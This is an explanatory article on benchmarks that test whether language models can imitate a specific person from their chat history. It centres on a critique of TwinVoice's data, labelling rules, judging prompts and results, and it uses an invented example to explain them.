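# Testing whether a language model can imitate a specific person from their chat history

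## What it means to imitate one particular person

To imitate one real person (the *target person*), a language model is given a record of their messages, posts or conversations (the *history*) and has to answer new messages as they would, with their opinions, memories and punctuation habits. Researchers often call the result a digital twin or a clone. *Fidelity* is how closely the imitation matches the person, by whatever measure a test uses.

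People want such imitations for different reasons. The most ordinary use is in email, where Gmail suggests replies that, according to Google, match the tone and style of the user's past messages. Survey and market researchers want stand-ins for their respondents. *Synthetic Personalities*, a 2026 paper on such stand-ins, treats each one as a lossy copy that only has to be close enough to give realistic answers. Developers of AI assistants want simulated users to train and test them on. Startups build simulations of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings, as CBS News reports in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more to the bereaved than perfect accuracy. A survey stand-in, however, is useless if it gets the person's opinions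 wrong, even if its tone is good. All these uses raise questions of privacy and consent, because a chat history also contains other people's messages.

### The task in one example

Callum, an invented example, is a nurse whose chat history covers four years of messages to friends. In one message, he swears after a bad crossing that he'll never get on a boat again. In another, sent this Tuesday, he complains about working nights until Sunday. He writes in lower case, skips apostrophes and rarely sends more than eight words. When his friend Dee asks whether he wants to catch the nine o'clock ferry on Saturday, his real reply is "9?? im on nights. also BOATS. no".

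The model is given the history and Dee's message, but not that answer. It writes, "Thanks so much for thinking of me! Unfortunately I'm working nights this week, and I'm not great on boats. Have a lovely time!" This reply gives Callum's reasons, but in a polite, professional tone unlike his. Another model might write "ye go on then, whats the plan", which sounds just like him but accepts an invitation he turned down.

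Testers keep Callum's real answer, called the *held-out reply*, from the model and use it as the correct answer. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of this ability, defines the task formally. Let H be the history, s the new message and r the held-out reply. A model M produces the reply M(H, s), and its score is sim(M(H, s), r), where sim is some measure of similarity. The model's result is its average score over many messages. Tests differ largely in their choice of sim.

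The formula treats r as the most likely thing the person could have said, which is an idealisation. Callum could just as well have sent "cant, working". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that the same person in the same situation could say many different things, so a model that doesn't match the held-out reply has not necessarily failed to imitate the person. They would rather ask whether the model's reply could pass for one of that person's.

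### Serving a user, playing a character, passing for human

Much personalisation research aims to tailor a model to a user rather than to imitate that user. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools "customized for you" from agents that "replicate you". *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave models long simulated chat histories in which users revealed their preferences while asking for something else, such as help with an email. The models then saw a new request with four reasonable replies, only one of which fitted that user. The correct reply is what a good assistant would say to the user, whereas an imitation has to produce what the user would say.

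Imitating a person can conflict with being the assistant that person wants. Callum may well want an assistant that writes careful, punctuated requests to swap shifts, but an imitation of Callum should not write them that way. An imitation also has to reflect the gaps in the person's knowledge. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to avoid expertise on subjects that the target person knows little about, which would be an odd requirement for an assistant.

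Playing a character is closer, but the model has already learned about the character in training. A model that plays Sherlock Holmes has read about the violin and Baker Street, but it has read nothing about Callum. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, distinguishes demographic personas (a type of person, such as an ancient Greek philosopher), character personas (celebrities, historical figures, fictional characters) and individualised personas, which developers build and keep updating from one user's data. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) describes imitating someone like Callum as simulation without a biography, and warns that the available record may not show the trait a question depends on. Lin, Dai and colleagues point out in *AI YOU Town* (2026) that character simulation treats traits as largely fixed, while a twin of a living person has to keep up with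 changing preferences.

A model can pass an ordinary Turing test without resembling any particular person. In Alan Turing's 1950 game, an interrogator exchanged written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her, and Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place. In modern versions, the interrogator simply judges which partner is human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, who chatted with a person and a model at once for five minutes, or 15 in a replication. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a character and a way of talking, and 36% of the time without one. The character was invented, so nobody could notice if the model got it wrong. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed real and simulated replies from one volunteer to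 both strangers and the volunteer's friends. Success with the strangers did not carry over to the friends.

### What a person says and how they say it

Callum's two imitations failed in different ways, and most tests try to tell such failures apart. Du and colleagues start from psycholinguistic evidence that language conveys both what people say and how they say it, and they divide imitation into six *capabilities*. Opinion consistency, memory recall and logical reasoning concern content, while lexical fidelity (word choice), persona tone and syntactic style (sentence structure) concern expression. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction through their choice of conversation topics, which include whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which takes hardly any knowledge of the person to discuss, and a favourite holiday, which takes a good deal.

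A model can get a person's writing style right but facts about them wrong because the evidence for each appears with different frequency in the chat history. Callum writes every message in lower case, so a model can learn this from almost any sample of his writing. His vow about boats appears in only one message out of thousands, so a model has to find that message to learn about it.

The opposite failure is to sound like an assistant instead of the person. Developers train most chat models to be helpful assistants, so their default style is polite, thorough and long. *Back in Style* (2026) singles out the tendency of such models to drift back to this style when the persona is given only once, at the start of a conversation. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5. Its comments on Reddit threads were close in content to what the real user had written, probably because they were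 long enough to cover most of the points, but they were wordy and hedged, like an assistant's.

Style and knowledge are hard to separate completely. Shi and colleagues concede that poor style also hurts a model's performance on the knowledge topics, and that people may bring personal matters into a debate about pizza. Callum's "BOATS", in capitals, for example, conveys both an opinion and a tone of voice.

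### Three ways to give a model the record

The simplest way is to paste examples of the person's messages into the prompt, the text a model reads before it replies. For their prompted models, Shi and colleagues had an experimenter pick one typical stretch of the person's chat, between 15 and 38 messages long. This requires few resources and works immediately, without changing the model. But even 38 of Callum's messages probably won't mention the bad crossing.

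*Retrieval* searches the whole history whenever a new message comes in. Software turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then finds the passages nearest to the current conversation and places them in the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues cut about ten years of one author's messages into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and fetched the 50 closest chunks, which filled about 25,000 of the roughly 31,000 tokens in each prompt. Dee's question about a ferry should bring up the messages about the boat, but may well miss those about the night shifts, which have little in common with ferries.

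Shi and colleagues had this kind of problem when their searches returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they built a layered memory. One model summarises the conversations, combines related summaries, and then generalises from the combinations (for example, "plays in quiz competitions, 2018 to 2020"). At reply time, a second model reads the generalisations and follows only the relevant ones back to the original episodes.

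*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on the target person's messages. Each training example pairs a conversation up to some point with the message the person sent next, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that message more probable. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. For a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,000 by *k* and the other *k* by 4,000. With *k* = 4, the setting that Guo and colleagues used, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost of a convincing imitation at under $5.

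Guo and colleagues illustrate what each method tends to contribute with replies to a question about favourite films and shows. Their fine-tuned model wrote a short, casual line about mysteries and sci-fi and asked the question back. The model with retrieval alone named *The Lord of the Rings*, but its phrasing sounded less like an individual's. The model with both methods replied, "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar. How about you?" These replies are good evidence of how the methods affect tone and detail, but weaker evidence of whether the model gets facts about the person right. In one reply the volunteer mostly likes action and fantasy, and in another mostly sci-fi, which can hardly both be right.

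### Yardsticks

The tests judge the result by five kinds of yardstick:

- **The held-out reply.** Testers measure how much the model's reply resembles the real one, or have the model pick the real one out from among *distractors*, wrong options that another person or a model wrote.
- **A model judge.** A second language model scores or ranks the imitation.
- **Acquaintance judges.** People who know the target person chat with the imitation, or rank its replies against real ones.
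- **Authorship software.** A program compares features of the writing and estimates whether two texts have the same author.
- **The person's own questionnaire answers.** The model fills in a survey as the target person, and testers count the matches.

No system can realistically score 100% on either the held-out reply or the questionnaire. In *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026), a system running on GPT-5.6-terra drafted answers to 216 emails for eight users. It scored 2.7 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, while plain retrieval scored 1.8. These scores are probably low more because there are many ways to answer an email than because the drafts were poor.

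People do not always give the same answers when they retake a questionnaire, so an imitation should not be expected to match them perfectly. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues with AI twins based on two-hour interviews and surveys. The twins matched their subjects' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 72.8% of the time. When the subjects retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The twins' rate was about nine tenths of the subjects' own.

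### Chance, sampling error and agreement

*Chance level* is the score that random guessing would get. With one real reply and three distractors it is 25%, so a score of 27% is barely better than guessing, while 60% is much better. It is 50% when a judge has to pick the real person from two chat partners, and about 17% when a judge picks a favourite from six replies, one of them real. Chats with a single partner have no fixed chance level, because a suspicious judge can call everybody a machine. A more useful comparison for these chats is how often judges accept the real person.

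*Sampling error* is the part of a result that comes from chance in which cases were tested. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran their game with people only. An interrogator chatted with a friend and with a second friend who was pretending to be the first. Interrogators found the right one in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit such a result, runs from 39% to 73%. The reported p-value of 0.58 means that random guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% in 58% of such experiments. The result is therefore compatible with interrogators who were guessing or who were rather good at the task. With 3,000 independent rounds, the same 57% would have narrowed the interval to between about 55% and 58%.

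Where judges supply the scores, it matters whether they agree, and raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each label 90% of replies "real", at random. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having looked at anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for those two judges and 1 for judges who always agree. It measures agreement, not accuracy, so two people with the same mistaken idea of Callum would score well. Du and colleagues used it to check GPT-5 as a judge on 50 items with four options each. Kappa was 0.646 between GPT-5 and human annotators, and 0.673 among the annotators. If all four options come up equally often, a kappa of 0.65 means agreement on about 37 of the 50 items, and the difference between the two kappas is about one item.

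## How TwinVoice divides imitation into six abilities

TwinVoice reports results for six abilities separately. One overall score for the imitation of Callum would not show whether the model forgot about the boats or just wrote too politely. The benchmark has written rules for deciding which abilities a reply involves. Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua, Rutgers and Fudan universities, released it in October 2025. They criticised most earlier tests for using synthetic dialogues and not analysing which abilities an imitation requires.

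The benchmark has 5,687 items. Each contains a history H, a new message s and a held-out reply r, as in the formula given earlier. H is a list of pairs, each made up of something another person wrote and the target person's answer. The model being tested is given H in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. It then either picks r out of four options or writes its own reply, which GPT-5 compares with r. In the multiple-choice form, the similarity function is 1 if the model picks r and 0 if it picks a distractor.

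A revised version came out in 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its abstract describes the same three data sets and six capabilities, but Du and colleagues dropped a sentence that put the models' average performance "considerably below the human baseline". Other researchers have started to use the benchmark. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses all 5,687 items as a multiple-choice test and keeps the six categories.

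### Where the people come from

The 2,000 "Social Persona" items come from *Pchatbot* (2020), a large collection of posts and replies from sources that include the Chinese microblog Weibo. Every reply carries a user ID and a timestamp, so researchers can gather one user's replies into a history. In one pair, somebody posts that it is hailing, which is really exciting, and another user answers that going out is more exciting. An exchange like this reveals very little about the second user, so a model has to learn nearly everything about them from the rest of their history.

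The filters for this set kept people whose average reply length was above 10 and removed the fifth with the lowest type-token ratio. This ratio measures word variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, so "no no no way" scores 2/4, or 0.5. It also falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. Unless the amount of text was held equal, the filter may have removed some people just because they wrote a lot.

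"Interpersonal Persona" has 2,500 Telegram items in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. The filters cut messages of fewer than five tokens, removed near-duplicates and kept only the top tenth by TF-IDF, a score that rises when a text uses words that are rare elsewhere. The length filter might remove Callum's "cant, working", and the TF-IDF filter would probably remove most of his grumbling about shifts. Selecting for unusual vocabulary is likely to make the target person easier to recognise than they would be from a random sample of their messages.

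Du and colleagues misleadingly describe the Telegram material as private dialogues. It comes from *The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (2020), which holds 317 million messages from 2.2 million users of about 27,800 channels. Its compilers were able to crawl those channels, so strangers could read them too. According to *TGDataset* (2023), a later and larger collection of channels, the Pushshift crawl started only from channels about right-wing extremist politics or cryptocurrency, so TwinVoice's Telegram users probably include disproportionately many people with those interests. More importantly for a test of imitation, people write differently to a channel full of strangers than Callum writes to Dee, and they have fewer shared memories to refer to.

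The remaining 1,187 items, "Narrative Persona", are speeches by characters in English-language fiction. Here the new message s is the narration that leads up to the speech. Du and colleagues chose fiction because comparable material from real people is hard to obtain and raises privacy concerns. But as with Sherlock Holmes earlier, the character may already be in the model's training data. When the model has to write the speech itself, the prompt also includes the speaker's name, so success on these items is weak evidence that a model could imitate someone who wasn't in its training data.

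The tested models could also have seen material from the other two sets during training, because both sources were public years before the models came out. Du and colleagues plan yearly updates to remove suspect items.

The histories are also short. For the Telegram and fiction items, the whole prompt is a few pages at most, whereas Callum's history covers four years. A model can therefore do well on memory in TwinVoice by noticing a relevant detail in a short text, without having to find one message among thousands.

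### The wrong options

The Telegram distractors are the most convincing. All three are real replies by other users to the same message, so neither the topic nor signs of machine writing give the answer away. The prompt lists writing style, tone and habits of expression as the criteria for choosing. It doesn't mention opinions or memories, although the benchmark also reports on those for the same items.

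On the microblog items, the distractors have to be plausible replies to the same topic. Given how Pchatbot is structured, other users' replies to the same post are the obvious source. No two options may have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way, so this threshold removes options that mean almost the same thing but keeps ones that are fairly similar. Another filter checks how well the options align with the persona. If it removes real replies that seem out of character, the task becomes easier than imitating someone in real life, because people often say things that are out of character.

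For the fiction items, a language model writes the distractors. It receives the scene, a description of the speaker and descriptions of three other characters, each with traits, goals and earlier lines. It then writes a line that would fit the scene for each of the other three. The lines must suit the book's period and must not contradict the scene or resemble the speaker's voice.

This procedure leaves clues to the answer that don't depend on knowing the character. Only the correct option is by the book's author, so a model that can tell the author's prose from machine-written imitations can often find the answer without reading the history. Length may also be a clue. The instructions recommend 8 to 28 words for a distractor, to match a typical line of the book, but the real speech can be any length. If three options have about fifteen words and the fourth has three, the fourth is probably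 correct. The distractors must also avoid the target's voice, so they differ from it more than they would by chance, whereas the Telegram distractors come from people who had no such instructions.

### The labelling rules

GPT-5 decides which capabilities each item involves. It reads the history, the new message and the real reply, and works at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose its most probable output each time. First it has to name one primary capability, the one that best fits the reply. Then it goes through all six and marks each as true or false, with a one-sentence justification for every "true". These are the rules it follows:

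| Capability | Core question | Present if | Not present if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion consistency | Does the reply reaffirm an opinion the person has already stated? | It clearly repeats an opinion that is explicit in the history | The opinion is new and on a new topic, however plausible, or is only general approval or dislike |
| Memory recall | Does the reply rely on background that an outsider would lack? | It refers, openly or implicitly, to a past event, personal detail or other context from the history | Anyone could fully understand it from the new message alone |
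| Logical reasoning | Does the reply justify or explain a claim? | It gives a reason, and the history shows a pattern of giving reasons | It is a bare statement of fact or feeling |
| Lexical fidelity | Does the reply contain a personal signature word or phrase? | The word, phrase or emoji pattern recurs in the history and is peculiar to the person | It is common slang, or a clever phrase that occurs once |
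| Persona tone | Does the reply have a non-literal tone, such as sarcasm, that is central to the persona? | The same non-literal tone recurs in the history, and the reply is a clear instance of it | Either condition fails |
| Syntactic style | Does the reply follow a distinctive structural habit? | The pattern is clear, repeated and non-standard, such as constant sentence fragments | It is ordinary conversational variation |

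The rules for expression are much narrower than the capability names suggest. Under them, lexical fidelity covers only catchphrases, though the term would ordinarily cover a person's whole vocabulary, including how often they write "maybe" or "actually". Much of what makes a writer recognisable is how often they repeat ordinary habits, and the rules have no label for that.

### Six real replies

Du and colleagues illustrate each capability with an example from Weibo, translated from Chinese and showing only the key lines of the history. Some of the examples fit the rules badly.

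In the example for opinion consistency, a user once wrote that they had watched a show for the actor Huang Zitao, whose acting they thought was great. Under a post about the finale of a series, the same user writes that they watched it for Liu Tao, whose acting keeps getting better. TwinVoice explains this as the same stance towards another actor. But an opinion of Liu Tao's acting is not an opinion of Huang Zitao's, and the rule excludes new opinions on new topics. The two comments share a way of talking about television, in which the user picks a show for one of its actors and then praises the acting. A model could use this habit to predict the reply without showing that it can keep track of a person's actual views.

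The memory example starts with a post about a teacher who loves LEGO so much that she buys it by the sack. In the history, the user has said that "Dan jie" looks like a serious child when she builds LEGO. The reply says that her eyes light up when she plays with it, and calls her "that adorable Wang Sansui". Du and colleagues argue that a reader needs earlier knowledge to work out who the nickname refers to. They are right, but the line of history they print doesn't include the nickname. If the rest of the history doesn't include it either, no model could have recalled it, and the item tests something closer to luck than memory.

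Logical reasoning has the clearest example. The user had noticed that there was no snow on the roof opposite and concluded that the house must be very warm inside. Under a post about drifting on ice, the user observes that the river channel is narrow and has a road next to it, and infers that the fall into the river probably did not come from drifting. Both comments infer a hidden cause from a visible detail, a habit of thought that a good imitation should share. But a comment satisfies the rule if it gives any reason for a claim and the person often gives reasons. The reason doesn't have to be good, or to match the person's tendency to argue from observation, authority or hearsay. A model could therefore give reasons as often as the person does and still reason quite differently.

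The example for lexical fidelity is a user who writes an exclamation equivalent to "OMG" about a dog and again about an aeroplane covered in crystals. The rule excludes common slang, but "OMG" is very common slang. The Chinese original may be a little more unusual, though the explanation describes it as colloquial. Recognising it would help a model distinguish this user from somebody who never writes it, but not from the many others who do.

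The tone example does satisfy its rule. After listening to a favourite star, the user wrote that their ears were pregnant, and now writes that an actress's long legs are about to give them a nosebleed. Both are adoring exaggerations that nobody would take literally. A person who is always gentle or always blunt would get no tone label, because gentleness and bluntness are literal. The rule therefore leaves out the most common failure of tone in imitations, sounding like a helpful assistant. The first imitation of Callum thanked Dee "so much" for thinking of him. Most people would call this a mistake of tone, but Callum's own reply probably wouldn't qualify for the tone label.

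The last example is a user who opens two comments with "Wow wow wow" and continues in short, breathless exclamations. Du and colleagues treat this as syntactic style because of how the user strings clauses together. It could just as well be lexical fidelity, since the user repeats the same phrase.

The procedure allows for such cases because the six true-or-false labels are independent, so one reply can have several. This is sensible, since people can express an opinion and use a catchphrase in the same message. But it also means that the six results are not separate measurements. A model that is good at spotting "Wow wow wow" may score higher on both lexical fidelity and syntactic style.

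### Callum's reply under the six rules

Callum turned down the ferry invitation with "9?? im on nights. also BOATS. no".

**Opinion consistency: true.** He has already said what he thinks of boats, and "BOATS. no" says it again.

**Memory recall** is true for this reply. Dee understands "BOATS" because she knows about the bad crossing, while a stranger would have to guess. "im on nights" is harder to label. It refers to a detail in the history, which counts in favour of the label, but anyone can understand it, which counts against. The two halves of the memory rule conflict in such cases, so if Callum had written only "cant, on nights till sunday", GPT-5 could reasonably have marked it either way.

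Whether the **logical reasoning** label applies depends on his other messages. He refuses and gives two reasons, so this reply qualifies, but the rule also requires a pattern of giving reasons. If he normally turns things down with "nah", the label is false, even though the model still has to work out the same two reasons to produce this reply.

**Lexical fidelity** is false because nurses everywhere say "on nights", and "BOATS" isn't a catchphrase of his. It would be true if he wrote "BOATS" in capitals every time anyone mentioned the sea.

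**Persona tone** is probably false. He uses capitals for comic horror, but he means what he says. The label would be true only if the reply were clearly non-literal and his history were full of non-literal messages.

**Syntactic style** is probably true, because the reply consists of fragments, which the rule lists as an example of a distinctive pattern. But lower case and missing apostrophes are so common in text messages that a strict reader could put them down to ordinary variation.

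The primary label is even harder to assign. The guidance reserves logical reasoning for replies that are clearly structured as a claim plus a justification, as this one is. It recommends memory recall when a reply would be confusing without the history, and syntactic style when a simple reply has one structural quirk. GPT-5 would probably choose memory recall, but three or four of the six labels are defensible. It might even choose logical reasoning as the primary label and then mark logical reasoning as false, because the second step has stricter conditions than the first.

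### When no label fits

Many real messages are less informative than Callum's. If he had replied "haha yes", the message would repeat no stated opinion, refer to nothing in particular, give no reason and contain no signature phrase, irony or unusual structure. All six true-or-false labels would correctly be false, but GPT-5 would still have to choose a primary label. Its instructions are to pick the least incorrect one if no signal is strong, with memory recall or syntactic style suggested for very generic replies, and memory recall recommended as a default for very short replies that depend on context.

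This matters because memory recall and syntactic style are the two weaknesses Du and colleagues single out in their ACL abstract. Almost anyone could have written a generic reply, so it is hard to attribute to a particular person. To the extent that a capability's results rely on primary labels, some of the apparent weakness in these two may come from the leftover items assigned to them under the instructions. Results based only on the true-or-false labels would avoid this problem, because "haha yes" would not count towards any capability.

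A second difficulty remains even when the labels are right. They describe what the real reply contains, and a model may find that reply by some other route. Put Callum's answer next to three from Dee's other friends:

- "Ooh yes, count me in! x"
- "Can't do Saturday, sorry. Sunday instead?"
- "What time does it get back?"

A model that recognises the lower case and missing apostrophes will pick Callum's reply without having found the message about the boat. If the item has the memory label, this counts as a success for memory recall. The true-or-false labels for style don't prevent this, since they add the item to other categories without removing it from this one. To isolate memory, at least one distractor would have to match Callum's style but get the facts wrong, such as "ye go on then, whats the plan". None of the three data sets is designed to include such distractors. Du and colleagues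 plan to add misleading options that test tone and stance in later versions.

The labels fit better when the model has to write the reply itself. If it accepts the ferry trip, it has clearly failed to use what Callum said about boats, however well it copies his spelling.

It is uncertain how accurately GPT-5 applies the rules, because the human annotators who checked it as a judge did not assign any capability labels. Any labelling mistakes are also likely to be missed memory labels, since GPT-5 can only apply that label if it detects the reply's connection to the chat history. When Callum makes a joke that only Dee would get, GPT-5 may well treat it as a plain remark and leave the memory label off. The memory category would then contain the fairly obvious references but miss the subtler ones, on which a friend would most easily catch an impostor.

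## How TwinVoice scores a model, and what the scores show

Models are much better at recognising a person's reply than at writing one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply out of four options 76.2% of the time. When it had to write the reply itself, GPT-5, acting as judge, matched its text to the real reply 47.9% of the time. Guessing would score 25% on either test. Du and colleagues ran seven models through these two tests and a third between June and September 2025.

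### Three tests on each item

In the multiple-choice test, the model reads the history, the new message and four replies, then picks one and gives a reason. For the microblog items, the model is instructed to put itself in the user's place and pick the reply the user would most likely send. For the Telegram items, it is told that the user wrote exactly one of the four replies and that other people wrote the rest. These tasks differ slightly. For example, a model might predict that Callum would probably ask Dee "What time does it get back?" and still identify "9?? im on nights. also BOATS. no" as the only reply with his spelling.

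In the other two tests, the model reads the history and the new message and writes one reply instead of choosing from options. GPT-5 then evaluates the reply in two ways.

The first is a matching task, and its published prompts are inconsistent. For the fiction items, GPT-5 receives the model's line and the four original options, and picks the option that best matches the line. The model succeeds if GPT-5 picks the real one. In the general prompt, GPT-5 receives a "Reference Reply" attributed to a specific user and picks the closest of several candidates. Read literally, this means the person's real reply is the reference and the model's reply is one of the candidates. If the procedure is actually the same as for fiction, the model's reply is the reference, and the prompt wrongly attributes it to the user. Du and colleagues write in a caption on their project page that the judge "selects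 the best candidate", which fits both readings.

This could change the results. For example, the polite imitation of Callum thanked Dee and mentioned his night shifts and his dislike of boats. In the fiction procedure, GPT-5 would compare the imitation with Callum's real reply and those of Dee's three other friends. It might match the imitation to Callum's reply because both mention boats, or to "Can't do Saturday, sorry. Sunday instead?" because of the tone. Under the literal reading of the general prompt, the judge would instead choose which is closest to Callum's real reply: the imitation or one of the three friends' replies. The imitation would probably win easily because it is the only candidate that mentions boats, even though it sounds nothing like him.

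The matching task mainly tests style in both directions. Du and colleagues use a general prompt that calls for a short justification focused on stylistic similarities, and they told the human annotators who repeated the task to focus on style over factual content. Yet the task's results also count towards the benchmark's memory recall scores.

### One number for three kinds of failure

In the last test, GPT-5 compares the model's reply with the real one on opinion, on logic and facts, and on style, then gives it a single score from 1 to 5. The replies to Dee in this table are invented, and their scores are the most likely ones under the rubric.

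| Score | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Opinion, logic and facts, and style all match, so the reply could replace the real one | "cant im on nights. and BOATS?? no" |
| 4 | Opinion, logic and facts match fully, with small differences in style | "Can't, I'm on nights. Also, boats. No." |
| 3 | The opinion matches, but the reply loses detail in its logic or style | "cant, working" |
| 2 | At least one of the three parts fails badly | "9?? its mums birthday. also BOATS. no" |
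| 1 | The reply is irrelevant or contradicts the real one | "ye go on then, whats the plan" |

The reply about his mother's birthday has Callum's opinion and style, but a made-up excuse. The polite imitation gets the facts right but not the style. It would probably get a 2 as well, because a complete mismatch of style is a major failure under the rubric. A developer could not tell from a 2 alone whether the model needs better access to Callum's memories or more practice with his spelling. GPT-5 could also justify giving the polite reply a 3, which the rubric defines as capturing what the person said but not how they said it.

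The score measures how close a reply is to the one message Callum happened to send, so a good imitation can score low. The reply with the lowest score is one of the best copies of his style, and "cant, working" gets only a 3, although he could easily have sent it.

Averaging also removes information about how much a model's scores varied. GPT-5's average of 2.13 could mean that 87% of its replies got a 2 and the rest a 3, or that 43.5% got a 1 and the rest a 3, which would make it a much more erratic imitator. For each reply, the judge also records whether the opinion is consistent, whether the logic and facts are faithful, and whether the similarity in style is high, medium or low. But the main results include only the average of the final scores, so readers can't tell from them which of the three parts failed most often.

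### Results by data set

The table gives results for four of the seven models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest of them, and DeepSeek-V3 did best among the models with openly available weights. "GPT-5" is the version Du and colleagues call GPT-5-Chat.

| Data set and test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblog, choosing | 34.9% | 42.6% | 46.9% | 53.9% |
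| Microblog, writing, matched | 26.0% | 34.1% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Microblog, writing, rated 1–5 | 2.57 | 2.77 | 2.73 | 2.67 |
| Telegram, choosing | 41.2% | 70.0% | 77.4% | 84.4% |
| Telegram, writing, matched | 40.1% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 52.9% |
| Telegram, writing, rated 1–5 | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Fiction, choosing | 66.3% | 81.0% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| Fiction, writing, matched | 46.2% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
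| Fiction, writing, rated 1–5 | 1.98 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Average, choosing | 47.5% | 64.5% | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Average, writing, matched | 37.4% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 47.9% |
| Average, writing, rated 1–5 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.12 |

The newer models were much better at choosing, but hardly better at writing, as measured by the 1-to-5 rating. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, the average rose by 24 percentage points for choosing and 11 for matching, while the writing rating rose by 0.1 points. Scores from automatic text comparisons also differed little. On BERTScore, which uses vectors to compare the meaning of two texts, all seven models scored between 75.8 and 76.9. Either the models had improved very little as writers, or these measures are too crude to detect the improvement. The highest rating a model can realistically get may also be low, since the person could have replied in several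 ways.

GPT-5 scored very slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on both writing averages, while Claude was clearly ahead on the choosing tasks, which need no judge. GPT-5 was judging a version of itself and also assigned the capability labels, so it may have favoured its own writing. The evidence for this is weak, because a 0.6-point lead is within sampling error and the automatic measures, which also need no judge, are split between the two models.

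Most of the models were best at choosing on the fiction items, which fits Du and colleagues' statement that fiction yields the highest scores. But all seven got their highest ratings on the microblog items, where they were worst at choosing, and their lowest on Telegram. One plausible reason for the difference is the filter that kept Telegram messages with unusual vocabulary, because rare words make a message easy to recognise as one person's but almost impossible to predict. Many microblog comments are short reactions to a post, so a model can get fairly close to the real comment without sounding like that user in particular.

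### How much of the gap is a failure to imitate

On average, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 28 points lower when writing a reply than when choosing one, and GPT-5 scores 23 points lower. Some gap is inevitable, because a model can choose correctly from one clue, such as Callum's missing apostrophes, but to write his reply it has to decide whether he accepts, find his reasons, and put them in his words.

Callum himself would not score 100% on the writing test. Suppose he had answered Dee twice, on different days, and his second answer was "cant, working". GPT-5 might well match this to "Can't do Saturday, sorry. Sunday instead?" and count Callum's own reply as a failed imitation. TwinVoice has only one real reply per item, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the model. To find out, testers would need a second real reply from the same person to the same message, and would check how often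 GPT-5 matched it to the first.

The fiction items probably exaggerate the gap between choosing a line and writing one. The model being tested gets almost the same instructions for writing the hero's line as the language model that wrote the three wrong options. GPT-5, as the judge, then has to match the tested model's line to one of those three or to the novelist's line. Any features common to machine-written dialogue would bias GPT-5 towards a wrong option, whereas in the multiple-choice test they would help the tested model rule out the wrong options. The scores are consistent with this: both GPT-5 and Claude score about 37 points lower at writing than at choosing on fiction, a bigger drop than on either of the other sets.

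This explanation is an inference from the prompts, and nobody has tested it on these items. It also can't account for the whole gap, because the average gap without the fiction set is still 24 points for Claude and 16 for GPT-5.

### Why some replies are easy to recognise

If models can recognize machine-written options, the 90% score for choosing on fiction overstates how well they know the characters. Indirect evidence suggests they can. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 read 998 conversations between people and chatbots, each without the user's last message, and tried to reconstruct that message. GPT-5 Mini then scored the real and reconstructed messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, lower in 11.8% and the same in the rest. GPT-5 Mini needed no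 knowledge of the individual users to do this. But chatbot requests are very different from dialogue in novels, and a novelist's line won't stand out by being brief or informal.

Models could also use memory of the books as a shortcut. The writing prompt contains advice on imitating nineteenth-century prose, which suggests that at least some of the novels are old and freely available, and so likely to be in the training data. The models did not recite the missing lines when they had to write them. Their overlap with the real words, measured by a version of BLEU that counts single words, was lower on fiction than on the other two sets. But a model may recognise a line that it couldn't reproduce.

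Neither shortcut explains every result. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose correctly on 63.3% of Telegram items but only 43.9% of fiction items, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 41.2% on Telegram and 66.3% on fiction. If the machine-written options were obvious to any language model, GPT-OSS-20B should have done better on fiction. Qwen 2.5-14B, which is smaller still to judge by its name, scored 60.5% on fiction, so it's hard to explain GPT-OSS-20B's low score by saying that small models remember fewer novels.

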